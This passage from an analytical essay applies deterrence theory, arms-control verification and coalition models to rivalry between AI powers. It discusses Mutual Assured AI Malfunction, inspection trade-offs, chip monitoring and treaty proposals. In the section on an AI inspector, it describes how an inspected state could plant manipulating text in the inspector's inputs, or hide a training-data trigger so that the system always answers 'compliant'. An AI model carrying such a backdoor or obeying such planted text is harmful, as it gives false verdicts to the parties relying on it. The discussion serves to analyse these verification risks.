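The table compares three arrangements. Under opacity, the attacker thinks it 60% likely that the defender would try to retaliate, and has a 10% chance of disabling the defender's retaliatory forces. Under full inspection, the attacker is certain that the defender would try to retaliate, but it has also studied the forces and has a 90% chance of disabling them. In the third arrangement, the attacker can read the defender's rule for retaliating but cannot examine its forces.

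| What the attacker can inspect | *q* | *s* | Chance of retaliation | Attacker's expected payoff | Smallest *G* that would tempt it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.54 | −8.5 | 23.5 |
| Rule and forces | 1 | 0.9 | 0.10 | +2.5 | 2.2 |
| Rule only | 1 | 0.1 | 0.90 | −17.5 | 180 |

Of the three arrangements, only full inspection leads to an attack. Inspecting the rule alone gives the strongest deterrence, since the prize would have to be 36 times larger before an attack became worthwhile. The last column uses a formula from *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), in which a first strike becomes worthwhile when the prize reaches [*I* + (1 − π)*D*]/π. Here π is the chance that the strike succeeds, *D* is the damage if it fails, and *I* is the cost of launching it, which the table sets to zero.

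Full inspection can strengthen or weaken deterrence. When *q* is 1, the chance of retaliation is 1 − *s*, where *s* is the attacker's chance of disabling the forces. Inspection therefore improves on opacity as long as *s* is below 46%. Between 46% and 80%, deterrence is weaker than under opacity but still holds, and above 80% it fails. Inspecting the rule helps most where rivals seriously doubt the defender's will to retaliate, as with a promise to defend an ally. If *q* were only 0.2, the chance of retaliation under opacity would be 0.18, and the attacker would attack unless it could read the rule.

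The size of *L* matters at least as much. If the attacker stood to lose 100 instead of 20, the threshold would fall below 5%, and even the exposed force in the middle row would deter an attack. Strategists whom the Japanese study calls optimists similarly hold that even a vulnerable nuclear arsenal deters a great deal. Powers that could do only modest damage in retaliation would have no such margin.

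It may be difficult for an AI system to reveal its rule for retaliation while hiding the forces that would carry it out. Myerson wants an adversary to know the conditions and scale of the punishment but not its time and place. This is easy enough when a president announces the policy and a submarine captain keeps the position secret. But if an AI system would plan and launch a retaliatory cyberattack itself, the code for its decision may also reveal its method. Someone reading the code might also find an input that makes the system conclude no attack has happened. A power would have to separate the decision code from the code containing operational details, then convince its rivals that the decision code they can inspect controls the hidden code.

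### What states show and what they hide

Military history suggests how large *s* can become. Lieber and Press (2017), in the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, describe how states have protected their nuclear forces by hardening them in silos, hiding them, and building many of them. Since 1985, better guidance has raised the chance that a warhead from an American submarine destroys a hardened silo from about 9% to about 90%. Hiding has become harder too. The American-led coalition struggled to find mobile Iraqi missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, but drones, better radar satellites and faster data processing have since made such missiles easier to find. These search methods don't need the other side's permission, so some inspection happens whether or not a treaty allows it.

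The jump from 9% to 90% does not translate directly into *s*, which also depends on the numbers of silos and warheads. If an attacker wants to destroy all 200 of a rival's silos and each shot is independent, two warheads per silo leave each silo a 1% chance of surviving. The chance that none survives is then 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. With three warheads per silo, it rises to about 82%. If a single surviving missile were enough for retaliation, those would be the values of *s*, and only the second would exceed the example's threshold of 0.2. In 1985, even ten warheads per silo would have left 39% standing.

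Real arsenals also include submarines and mobile missiles, and many strategists doubt that anyone could destroy them all. *The End of MAD?* (Glaser, 2025) introduces studies of small satellites, machine learning, cyber weapons and other new technologies, which overall suggest that American prospects of limiting the damage from a nuclear war are "poor and declining". Fearon reaches a similar view in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, even for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that can do most valuable tasks at least as well as people. A disarming strike is too complex to trust without a real-world test, which no one can run, and the defender can respond with decoys, random movements and systems cut off from outside networks. But Mueller adds that what leaders believe matters as much as the truth. A country that wrongly fears its arsenal is about to become useless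 may strike while it still can. Inspection could calm that fear by letting the country see that its rival has no way to disarm it.

If inspection is mutual, the defender also learns how the attacker plans to disable its forces and can repair the weakness. During the 1960s the United States was very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines and kept this secret. When a spy ring told the Soviets, they found countermeasures, and Green and Long report that it took the Americans years to recover part of the ability. According to East German intelligence, the United States also had a program in the early 1980s called CANOPY WING, meant to interfere with Soviet command and control, including that of strategic nuclear forces. The United States gave the Soviets no hint of the program, apparently because they could have fixed the weakness fairly easily. If each side had been able to read the other's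 plans, CANOPY WING would have been of little use. Under mutual inspection, then, *s* depends on whether the defender can repair a weakness before the attacker uses it. This may be possible for a software flaw that takes hours to fix, but not for a missile silo that is vulnerable because it cannot move.

Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal?*, found that states are more likely to reveal a secret capability when they could replace it and when the adversary may be slow to counter it. A state can sometimes show what a weapon does without showing how. The United States let the Soviets learn that its stealth aircraft worked while feeding them misleading technical information, and as of 1988 the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet countermeasure. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, recommends revealing the capability while concealing the technical data. This approach is close to the last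 row of the table, where the rival can verify the threat but not the means of delivering it. But the deception that protected stealth would be much harder to keep up between powers that inspect each other closely.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The main current proposal for deterrence between AI powers relies on the threat of sabotage. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They are concerned with superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that alone controlled superintelligence might be able to dominate every other state, so its rivals would sabotage any project that looked like a bid for dominance rather than wait for it to succeed. Each state would expect this and hold back.

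MAIM would begin with states spying on one another's AI projects. A state that found a threatening project would follow an agreed ladder of responses, from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, missile strikes on data centers. States would leave their projects vulnerable to keep the threat credible, and build data centers far from cities to limit the harm. They would discuss which activities would provoke a response, and in time AI systems might help inspect data centers so that states relied less on spies.

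Nuclear deterrence requires each side to protect its nuclear forces from attack, whereas Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) requires each side to leave its most valuable AI project open to destruction and protect only its means of sabotage. MAIM aims for stability, in the sense that no power eliminates another, but it relies on a threat that could start a war.

The threshold model applies with one addition. Let *d* be the chance that rivals notice a bid for superintelligence in time, and let *s* now be the chance that the project survives an attempt to sabotage it. Racing is not worthwhile when *dq*(1 − *s*) exceeds *G*/(*G* + *L*). With *G* = 5, *L* = 20, *q* = 1 and *s* = 0.1, rivals need only a 22% chance of noticing. But world dominance would be a larger prize. If *G* were 80, the threshold would be 0.8 and rivals would need an 89% chance.

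Arnold (2025), in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, argues that states cannot observe one another's AI progress well enough for deterrence to work. Spies can count chips and data centers, but progress also comes from new algorithms and model designs that outsiders cannot see. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with R1, a model that had needed far less computing infrastructure than its American competitors. Progress may also come too quickly for spies to report and governments to act, or be spread over many laboratories and sites. Finally, spying can raise tensions, because an agent who learns how close a rival is to superintelligence may also learn how to build it.

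Arnold describes two ways a state could misjudge a rival's AI program. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake it for a race to superintelligence and attack. Or it might miss a new design and let China win. Missing a real threat could be fatal, so each side has reason to attack on weak evidence. Each knows this about the other, which gives it reason to attack first. False alarms also damage deterrence, as Myerson's formula describes, because a state that expects sabotage even when its data centers run ordinary services gains little by giving up the race.

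Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that poor visibility is a problem for any race to superintelligence, and that MAIM at least gives states talks, warnings and verification in place of unplanned attacks. They propose drawing a line at an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely on their own. One objection is that a recursion might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, but they answer that most projections put it at months to years. They also deny that deterrence needs an exact line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, but they have never specified how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested the threshold.

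The first reply is correct about where the danger comes from, but it doesn't make the trigger any easier to observe. Under MAIM, a state close to the line has a strong reason to understate its progress, and Arnold expects states to use disinformation to do so. Hendrycks and Khoja would treat a refusal to be open as evidence of hostile intentions. That works if states have already agreed on what openness requires, but much less well if every secretive laboratory counts as a threat.

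Rival powers could better detect a recursion, in which AI systems do AI research with little human supervision, if they could inspect one another's AI projects. An inspector could see which systems were doing the research and how much people still supervised them, instead of relying on electricity bills and chip orders. This requires much deeper access than counting chips, and it again raises the danger that the inspector copies what it sees.

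Other critics doubt that the threat would deter even with good information. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argue that MAIM lacks features that made nuclear deterrence work, such as reliable retaliation and certainty about who attacked. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM depends on neither, because sabotage comes before the rival has won and works even if nobody can prove who did it.

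Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND make a stronger objection, that a state loses about as much by abandoning a project as by having it sabotaged, so it might as well try. In the model, *L* = 0 if sabotage would leave the state no worse off than giving up. The threshold is then 1, and any chance of success is worth taking. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage would still slow the project and that protecting it would take money and staff. This is a reasonable defence of sabotage as a way to delay a rival, but in making it they concede that losing the project may not be enough to deter one. Deterrence would need a further penalty, and the risk of war rises with the size of the penalty.

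The vulnerability that MAIM relies on may not last either. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) prefers MAIM to an open race but notes that better AI-driven monitoring could make covert sabotage increasingly difficult. If projects also became resistant to cyberattacks, only the threat of missiles would remain, which the paper calls dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want states not to protect their projects too well, though each state would be tempted to protect its own.

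### Sabotage in RAND's models of the race

Two models from RAND, an American research organization, suggest what the United States and China might do without such arrangements. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), two countries each choose between a baseline pace and a faster one that puts less effort into reducing risk. The model assumes that exactly one of them develops AGI. Both tend to speed up when the advantage of being first outweighs the perceived risk of haste. When the risk is greater, they may still speed up, but cooperation becomes more stable. In the model, neither country can damage the other's project.

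*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models a race in which countries can sabotage each other. In its one-round Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation gives the highest economic growth, but both countries choose sabotage anyway. Root then adds "wonder weapons" that might follow from an AGI breakthrough, repeated rounds, and the possibility of a preemptive strike, each of which makes the competition worse. Repetition usually helps players cooperate, but in a race, a country that falls behind in one round may be unable to punish anyone in the next.

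In MAIM, a country can avoid sabotage by behaving well, but in Root's basic game both countries sabotage each other. If each expects sabotage whatever it does, the threat gives neither a reason to hold back. Sabotage deters only if it depends on what the other side does and each side can see that it does. Readable programs could make this possible. If each country's program follows a rule to leave the rival's projects alone as long as the rival's program does the same, cooperation can be an equilibrium of the one-round game, as it is with CliqueBot and DupocBot. But the rule would have to cover each country's covert units, which are the part of a government least likely to open its files to inspection.

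Root finds better prospects for cooperation when the model includes dangers that build up for both countries, such as misuse, loss of control over the AI systems, or their spread to others. The two countries then have reason to work together to keep dangerous AI out of other hands. But a shared danger does not automatically restrain a country that is falling behind. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* compares the race with a nuclear standoff, where a country that waits survives as long as its rival fears retaliation. In its model of the AGI race, waiting is not safe, because the loser cannot retaliate and ends with almost nothing, and it also suffers the full disaster if the winner loses control of its AI system.

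Some analysts therefore want to make a lost race less disastrous. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, recommend that the United States build up defences against AI-enabled attack however fast its rivals progress. In the threshold model, resilience reduces *G* because a rival that pulls ahead gains less by attacking. If *G* fell from 5 to 1 while *L* stayed at 20, the threshold would drop from 0.2 to just under 0.05, and a 10% chance of retaliation would be enough for deterrence. Even the defender whose rule and forces were both open to inspection would then be safe from attack.

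## Arms-limitation treaties and the risk of showing too much

Rivals who fear an arms race can agree to limit what each builds, but they seldom do. Governments spent about $2.7 trillion on their armed forces in 2016, or 2.2% of world output, and most arm without an agreed limit. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, find this puzzling because two states could negotiate the same outcome they would reach by arming against each other, and save the money spent on arms.

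Coe and Vaynman argue that arms-limitation treaties are rare because inspections reveal more than whether a state is complying. Someone who visits a base to check that it holds no banned missiles also learns how to attack it. Fear of secret cheating, the usual explanation, can't fully account for the rarity of these treaties, because a state that keeps its word can prove it by opening its bases and factories to the other side.

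### Too little inspection or too much

Coe and Vaynman model two states, A and B, that have a continuing dispute, such as one over territory, and settle it anew in each round. B might arm, and A might inspect B. Without a deal, B arms because arming successfully would force A to offer better terms, and A may respond by arming or attacking. Under a deal, B doesn't arm, and A offers it better terms in return. The deal survives only if neither state gains by breaking it.

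B keeps its word when

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ(*W* − *V*) − *k*.

The right-hand side is B's expected gain from cheating. An attempt to arm costs *k* and succeeds with probability λ. Success raises B's payoff from *V*, what it gets if the deal collapses, to *W*. The left-hand side is what B risks. *S* is what the two states save by avoiding a war or an arms race, and the most A can offer B for good behavior. B loses *S* if the attempt succeeds, since everyone then sees the new weapons. If the attempt fails, A notices with probability τ, and B loses *S* in that case too. The factor δ discounts payoffs that come a round later.

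Suppose the disputed goods are worth 10 in total, and a war would leave A with 6 and B with 3, so peace saves 1. Arming would raise B's payoff to 9. Each attempt to arm costs 0.3 and succeeds one time in five, and δ is 0.9. B then expects to gain 0.9 × 0.2 × 6 − 0.3 = 0.78 by cheating. Its expected loss is 0.9 × (0.2 + 0.8τ), which reaches 0.78 when τ is about 83%. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum value of τ the transparency requirement.

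A can also break the deal. If inspection shows A how to win a war easily, A may do better to attack than to keep rewarding B's restraint. B can anticipate this, shut the inspectors out and arm openly. The deal holds only if each state gets at least as much from it as from breaking it, so their payoffs from breaking it must not add up to more than the 10 they have to share. In the example, A's payoff from war can rise from 6 to about 6.13 before the total exceeds 10, a limit called the security requirement.

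| What A can inspect | Chance of catching B | A's payoff from war | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so it relies on satellites and spies | 50% | 6 | No deal, because B would cheat |
| One declared factory | 90% | 6.05 | Deal |
| Any site at any time | 99% | 6.5 | No deal, because A would attack |

Visits to one factory work here because they reveal a lot about cheating and little about anything else. If every inspection thorough enough to reassure A also raised A's war payoff well above 6.13, no level of inspection would work, and the two states would arm or fight even though both would prefer a deal.

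Conversely, Coe and Vaynman prove that if inspection revealed only whether B was arming, some level of inspection would always support a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat. In their model, then, inspection prevents a treaty only through the other information it reveals.

The trade-off between verifying compliance and protecting secrets is probably harshest when a weapon is small, quick to produce, hard to tell from civilian goods or kept near other secrets. AI systems fit all four descriptions. A trained model is a file that can be copied quickly, the same chips can serve a weapons program or a translation service, and a leading laboratory keeps its most valuable secrets on the machines an inspector would want to examine.

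### Palaces, battleships and missile factories

After the Gulf War of 1991, the United States wanted proof that Iraq had given up its weapons of mass destruction. Iraq had suspended its programs by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It obstructed inspectors anyway, most often at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the offices of the Special Security Office. The palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but Saddam also lived in them. The Special Security Office both concealed the weapons programs and protected Saddam. The United States was helping Iraqis who wanted to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. On captured tapes, senior officials discuss whether granting the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. American officials took the refusals as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

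Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not aircraft or armies. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could keep count, and the Washington and London naval treaties needed no inspectors. Aircraft were harder to track because a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers. Inspectors could have checked the factories, as they did in Germany under the Treaty of Versailles. Britain refused to admit them because its stocks of war material had run dangerously low. It also feared that inspections would show France, which relied on a British guarantee against Germany, how little that guarantee was worth. Inspections that expose a power's weakness may therefore drive away its allies as well as surprise its enemies.

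Most Cold War arms agreements covered weapons that each side could monitor without inspectors, though a few allowed inspections. Talks on a freeze failed in 1964, but the similar Strategic Arms Limitation Talks succeeded a few years later, after satellites had made it possible to count missile silos. Satellites couldn't reliably track the small mobile missiles that the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 abolished. The United States first proposed inspections of any site at any time, then decided that it could not accept such inspections itself. The final treaty allowed much narrower access. For one production plant, the Americans devised a sensor to show whether a departing missile was the banned type without revealing technical details of the permitted ones.

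These rivalries account for almost 40% of all arming in the past two centuries, but that figure doesn't measure how much of the arming the trade-off caused. Officials who dislike a treaty for other reasons can always cite security. Still, as early as 1951, a CIA report weighed which side would learn more from inspections. The missile treaty is also good evidence, because the main change between failure and success was how much each side thought it would reveal. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* is more hopeful about arms control in general, arguing that the record shows agreements are possible in tense times as well as calm ones, though they still need to balance transparency against secrecy.

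### An inspector that answers only yes or no

Coe and Vaynman suggest that a third party could avoid the trade-off by inspecting everything and disclosing only whether a state is complying. But it is hard to find one that both sides trust. Each may suspect the third party of favoring the other or of letting in spies, since the United States reportedly placed spies among the United Nations inspectors in Iraq.

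An AI system might make a better inspector than a person because its memory can be destroyed afterward. Suppose A and B build one together, check each other's work, and run it on a sealed machine inside B's territory. The system examines B's production records, sensor readings, messages and source code, and outputs only "compliant" or "not compliant". Both sides then watch technicians destroy the machine's memory.

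B needs to trust that only the answer leaves the room, which it can largely ensure by guarding the building and controlling the cables. A has to trust much more, because B supplies the inputs and can leave out a secret factory, doctor its files or plant text in them that manipulates the system. Either side might also have slipped a hidden trigger into the training data, so that a certain phrase always makes the system answer "compliant". Inspecting the trained system would not settle whether it has such a trigger, because human observers can't yet follow most of what happens inside such a model, as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) points out.

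A series of yes-or-no answers can also reveal too much. Twenty are enough to pick out one item among a million, so if A could choose a new question every week, it could locate a submarine within months. The treaty would therefore have to fix the question in advance.

Mistakes may be the hardest problem. If the system wrongly reports a violation 1% of the time and runs once a month, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten years is 1 − 0.99¹²⁰, or about 70%. Coe and Vaynman leave false alarms out of their model and note that frequent ones would make a deal harder to sustain, because a state that complied might still be punished. A system that reports only a verdict makes this worse, since B cannot show what the system got wrong without opening its own files. An alarm could instead prompt human inspectors to visit one site, which would expose some secrets, but only on the rare occasions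 when the system reported a violation.

### Checking a computation without seeing it

Cryptography offers a way to avoid relying on a jointly built machine. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else about the data. B would first publish a fingerprint of an AI model, a short code computed from the file that changes if anyone alters it. B could later publish a proof that the model with this fingerprint scored below an agreed danger level on an agreed test. A could check the proof on its own computers, so it would have to trust the mathematics but not B's engineers.

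The weak point is that a valid proof shows only that one file passed the test. B could still be running a different file or have another one as well. Producing the proof also takes far more computing than the calculation it covers, a heavy burden when that calculation is a training run on thousands of chips.

Rerunning a sample of the declared work takes less computing than rerunning all of it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, describes using a small cluster of chips, which both sides accept as physically secure, to repeat parts of the work that a data center has declared. Inspectors then use power meters to check that the declared work accounts for the electricity the center used. If B has falsified 1% of its records and the inspectors rerun 300 segments at random, the chance that they miss every false one is 0.99³⁰⁰, or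 about 5%. B must hand over its records before it learns which segments the inspectors will pick. The method fails if honest reruns give slightly different results, as they often do on AI chips, or if B designs code and data that pass the check while serving another purpose.

### Watching chips and data centers

Baker and colleagues, who drew on 18 expert interviews, divide the task in two. Inspectors have to confirm that the declared uses of AI chips follow the rules, and also that nobody is using chips in secret, whether in a known data center or a hidden one. Their report covers only large-scale work, meaning thousands of chips running for months, and assumes that a state may be determined to cheat. They describe six methods, each of which could in principle verify compliance by itself:

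| Method | What the inspector gets | What the parties must trust | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Logs of what the chips did | The chips and their suppliers | Unsolved technical problems, and some chips may need replacing |
| Taps on the links between chips | Data traffic to compare with declared uses | A device that both sides have vetted | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
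| Power meters and sample reruns | A check that declared work is real and complete | The meters and a separate secured cluster | Unsolved technical problems, and equipment that nobody has yet made |
| Whistleblower programs | Reports from staff | That some insiders would speak up | Depends on how many people are in on it and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inconsistencies between accounts | That staff can't lie undetected | Skilled liars |
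| National intelligence | Whatever spies can find | Very little | Adversarial, and hard for others to confirm |

Verification methods that rely on people could start with little preparation. Baker and colleagues expect that states could probably get around methods that rely on chips and devices until researchers make substantial progress. They found plausible ways to address every obstacle they identified, but many of the technologies have not been built or stress-tested. They also warn that verification could leak secrets and concentrate power, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any use of it for enforcement.

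Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, argues that research done now would make later agreements cheaper and less threatening to security, but that detailed rules for mobile AI devices, such as those in weapons, face severe political obstacles. According to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), self-reporting by developers can't replace outside checks, and a single company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. Tracking chips would therefore require the cooperation of relatively few firms.

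### A proposed ban on superintelligence

Scher and colleagues, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, turned these methods into a draft treaty in November 2025. The United States and China would lead a coalition to stop anyone from building superintelligence until researchers knew how to do so safely, which might take decades. The main limits concern training runs, measured in FLOP, or the number of arithmetic operations a run uses:

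| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Training below 10²² FLOP | Free |
| More than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, in one place | Only in monitored facilities |

The limits are strict enough that the treaty would have banned the training of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which used about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. At roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second each, they would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and about two years to reach 10²⁴. A group that hid a permitted number of chips could therefore cross the upper limit, but only slowly.

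Better algorithms would undo this. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in a little over four years a training run of 10²² FLOP would match one of 10²⁴ FLOP today. The treaty therefore also bans research that leads towards superintelligence or would weaken verification. Inspectors would enforce that ban through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. This is easier than it sounds, because perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. But the treaty depends on noticing a few researchers with a new idea, who are much harder to detect than a building full of chips.

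Scher and colleagues thought the plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once, but they acknowledged that the political will was missing and warned that delay would weaken the plan. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also uses computing thresholds, but explicitly as a stand-in. Its preferred rule would let a project proceed only after an international body approved a safety case, an evidence-based argument that the system is safe, but the paper concludes that the science is not yet developed enough to write such a rule.

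### Who is asking for these tools

Demand has grown since then, at least among people who build AI. On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the United States government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories that day, and Willison (2026) reported 1,324 on August 2. Amodo, in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, took the letter as a call for verification technology, which would let the two countries slow down without trusting each other.

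IFP's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* examined the letter's reasoning. It found good evidence of rapid progress towards AI systems that do AI research by themselves, but less certainty about how much this would speed up AI development or what risks would follow. It still recommended some preparation, partly because a public backlash might otherwise lead to badly designed bans.

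Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, signed the letter and then proposed his own plan. In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wanted outside evaluators to work inside every leading AI company with the same access as employees, much as supervisors do inside banks. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on limits, and their governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones while "taking seriously the challenges of verifying compliance". In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves, and a managed pace for the most advanced AI. Unlike Scher and colleagues, Amodei considers a halt neither feasible nor desirable. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles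 for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expected legislation to have better prospects after Democrats take control of Congress in January, though the White House may resist it.

Embedded evaluators could verify far more than a power meter could, but if they worked for a rival state, they would also learn more of the laboratory's secrets. A Chinese evaluator with an employee's access to an American laboratory would see the methods that American policy tries to keep from China.

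Governments have so far agreed to much less. In September 2026, China and the United States agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the White House expected the talks to begin by November. Such a channel carries only what each government chooses to send, so it does not provide verification by itself.

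### Counting chips and reading intentions

The verification plans of 2025 and 2026 all mainly check what a country has and what it has done, such as how many chips it owns, what ran on them, and how a declared model scored on a test. A could not learn from these checks whether B intends to break the agreement later. Mutual inspectability would go further, because if A could read B's decision procedure, it could see whether B would cheat given the chance.

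It could also ease the trade-off itself. In Coe and Vaynman's model, B limits inspection because A cannot commit to not exploiting what it learns. If B could read A's decision procedure and confirm that A will never use inspection data to attack while B complies, A's better prospects in a war would no longer threaten B. Inspection of any site at any time, which ruined the deal in the earlier example, would then support one.

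Nobody is close to offering that assurance. Scher and colleagues write that no one can say with certainty why an AI system made a particular choice, or how it would behave in situations unlike its training. Moreover, in 2026 people still decide whether a state attacks, and inspectors can't read their minds. Even for powers run by AI systems, letting a rival inspect the decision procedure might expose the forces that deter an attack. Chip counting is cruder, but it may be safer for the inspected side, because a rival learns how large a data center is without learning how its owner thinks.

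### Keeping several powers or freezing the leaders in place

A treaty that works will lock in some arrangement, and the powers may disagree about what it should be. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) shows that states have sought arms control for disarmament, stability and advantage, often all at once. The Nixon administration pursued all three in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972.

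A treaty can help preserve several powers by capping their growth. In the world of 3, 4 and 5, C's growth could first make it worth attacking and then make it too strong for A and B to defeat together. A verified cap prevents both outcomes. The treaty has to limit the right things, though. If it cut defensive weapons and so lowered the cost of conquest from 5 to 4.5, C would be worth attacking at its present size.

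However, a treaty that fixes each side's share of power at its present level favors whoever is ahead. Suppose A's strength is 3 and grows by 10% a year, while C's is 5 and grows by 5%. Without a treaty, A would catch up in about 11 years, but the treaty would prevent that. Between the wars, France wanted inspections largely to assure itself that Germany would stay weaker, and the Washington treaty allowed Japan three tons of battleship for every five allowed to Britain or the United States. Japan later abandoned the naval limits, and Germany abandoned those imposed on it.

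Amodei wants to pace AI development without sacrificing the American lead, and he pairs coordination with China with continued controls on exports to it. China would have little reason to open its data centers to verify an arrangement that kept it behind, unless it feared an uncontrolled AI system more than American superiority. It could plausibly have that fear, which is the strongest reason to think a trailing power might sign.

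Scher and colleagues say that the United States would instead give up its lead under their treaty. A common ceiling on training would let China catch up to that ceiling, which a fixed ratio would not. But countries could go on using models they already have, so those that trained models above the ceiling before the ban would keep them, and latecomers could not build their equals. The United States and China would be the first members of the council that runs the agreement. Other countries could join in return for security and access to AI infrastructure. Those that refused would face export controls, perhaps sanctions and, if they tried to build superintelligence, action to disrupt the attempt. Such a treaty might preserve two powers and prevent a third from rising. There is also a danger that its enforcers become a ruling power themselves.

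Much then depends on whether the limits are equal and whether the weaker parties get something for accepting them. The War on the Rocks analysis recommends preserving parity and symmetry in future agreements. Parity is harder to maintain over time, because a treaty that caps training but not the number of monitored chips leaves the leaders with more machines to run whatever the treaty allows. If the cap is ever lifted, they will also be the first to train larger systems.

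## Coalitions against a third power

A treaty that limits weapons doesn't stop two powers that obey it from attacking the third. In the world of 3, 4 and 5, A and B could gain by destroying C only because their pact also covered what happened afterward. Without a binding promise, A has to consider whether B will attack it once C is gone, and that risk may be enough to keep A from joining the attack on C, so that all three survive. This is the strongest formal argument that distrust protects a world of several powers. By the same reasoning, mutual inspection could do harm by removing that distrust.

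### Why the weakest power refuses

In *Coalition Formation in Political Games* (2006), Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin worked out the argument for political groups such as military juntas. They published a revised version in 2008 as *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies*. In their model, each member has a fixed amount of power. Any group with more than half of the total can remove everyone else, and those it removes lose their power for good. The survivors share the resources in proportion to their power. Nobody can make a binding promise about what to do next.

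One assumption differs from the earlier example, where an attack by a single power always failed. Here a power can conquer alone if it is stronger than all the others put together. Suppose A and B remove C. B now has 4 of the remaining 7 units of power, which is more than half, so B removes A. The other pairs have the same problem:

| Pair | Victim | Pair's power (more than 6 wins) | What happens next |
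|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | C | 7 | B removes A |
| A and C | B | 8 | C removes A |
| B and C | A | 9 | C removes B |

In each pair, the weaker partner refuses to join an attack on the third power because it can see that it would be the next victim. B would attack C with A's help, but A won't give it. All three powers survive, although any two could defeat the third and none has promised to defend the others.

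In general, a group is self-enforcing if no smaller group inside it has more than half of its power and is itself self-enforcing. A single power is always self-enforcing, since it has no rival within the group. Two unequal powers are not, because the stronger can remove the weaker. Three powers can be, if none of them outweighs the other two. One can check a group of any size by first checking the smaller groups inside it. Acemoglu and colleagues proved that, apart from ties, this rule gives exactly one ruling group for any distribution of power. If several self-enforcing groups could win, the one with the least total power forms, because its members get the largest shares.

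When the powers are nearly equal but no two groups tie exactly, the self-enforcing group sizes are 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on, each twice the previous size plus one. A group of four can't last, because any three of its members form a majority that will hold together afterward. Groups of five or six also shrink to three. A group of seven lasts because a majority needs at least four members, and groups of four, five or six would break up later.

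| Powers at the start | Powers that survive |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1 |
| 3 to 6 | 3 |
| 7 to 14 | 7 |
| 15 | 15 |

Distrust therefore preserves several powers but does not protect every one of them. If there are four near-equal powers, three of them destroy the fourth, and the three survivors are then safe from one another.

A coalition may remove the strongest power. Suppose A, B and C face a fourth power, D, with a strength of 10, which brings the total to 22. D can't win alone, and none of the others can safely join it, because D outweighs any two of them combined and would remove its partners later. A, B and C have a combined strength of 12, which is more than half, and they already know that they can live together, so they remove D. If D's strength were 13, it would outweigh the other three combined and rule alone.

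### What the protection depends on

A has to look ahead. In peace it gets 3/12 of the world's resources, or a quarter, in every round. If it joins B against C it gets 3/7, or about 43%, for one round and then nothing. With a discount factor δ, which measures how much the next round matters compared with this one, peace is better for A when

(1/4)/(1 − δ) > 3/7,

which means δ > 5/12. A power that cares less than about 42% as much about the next round as about this one will take the deal. B will then remove it and end up alone, although C was the strongest at the start.

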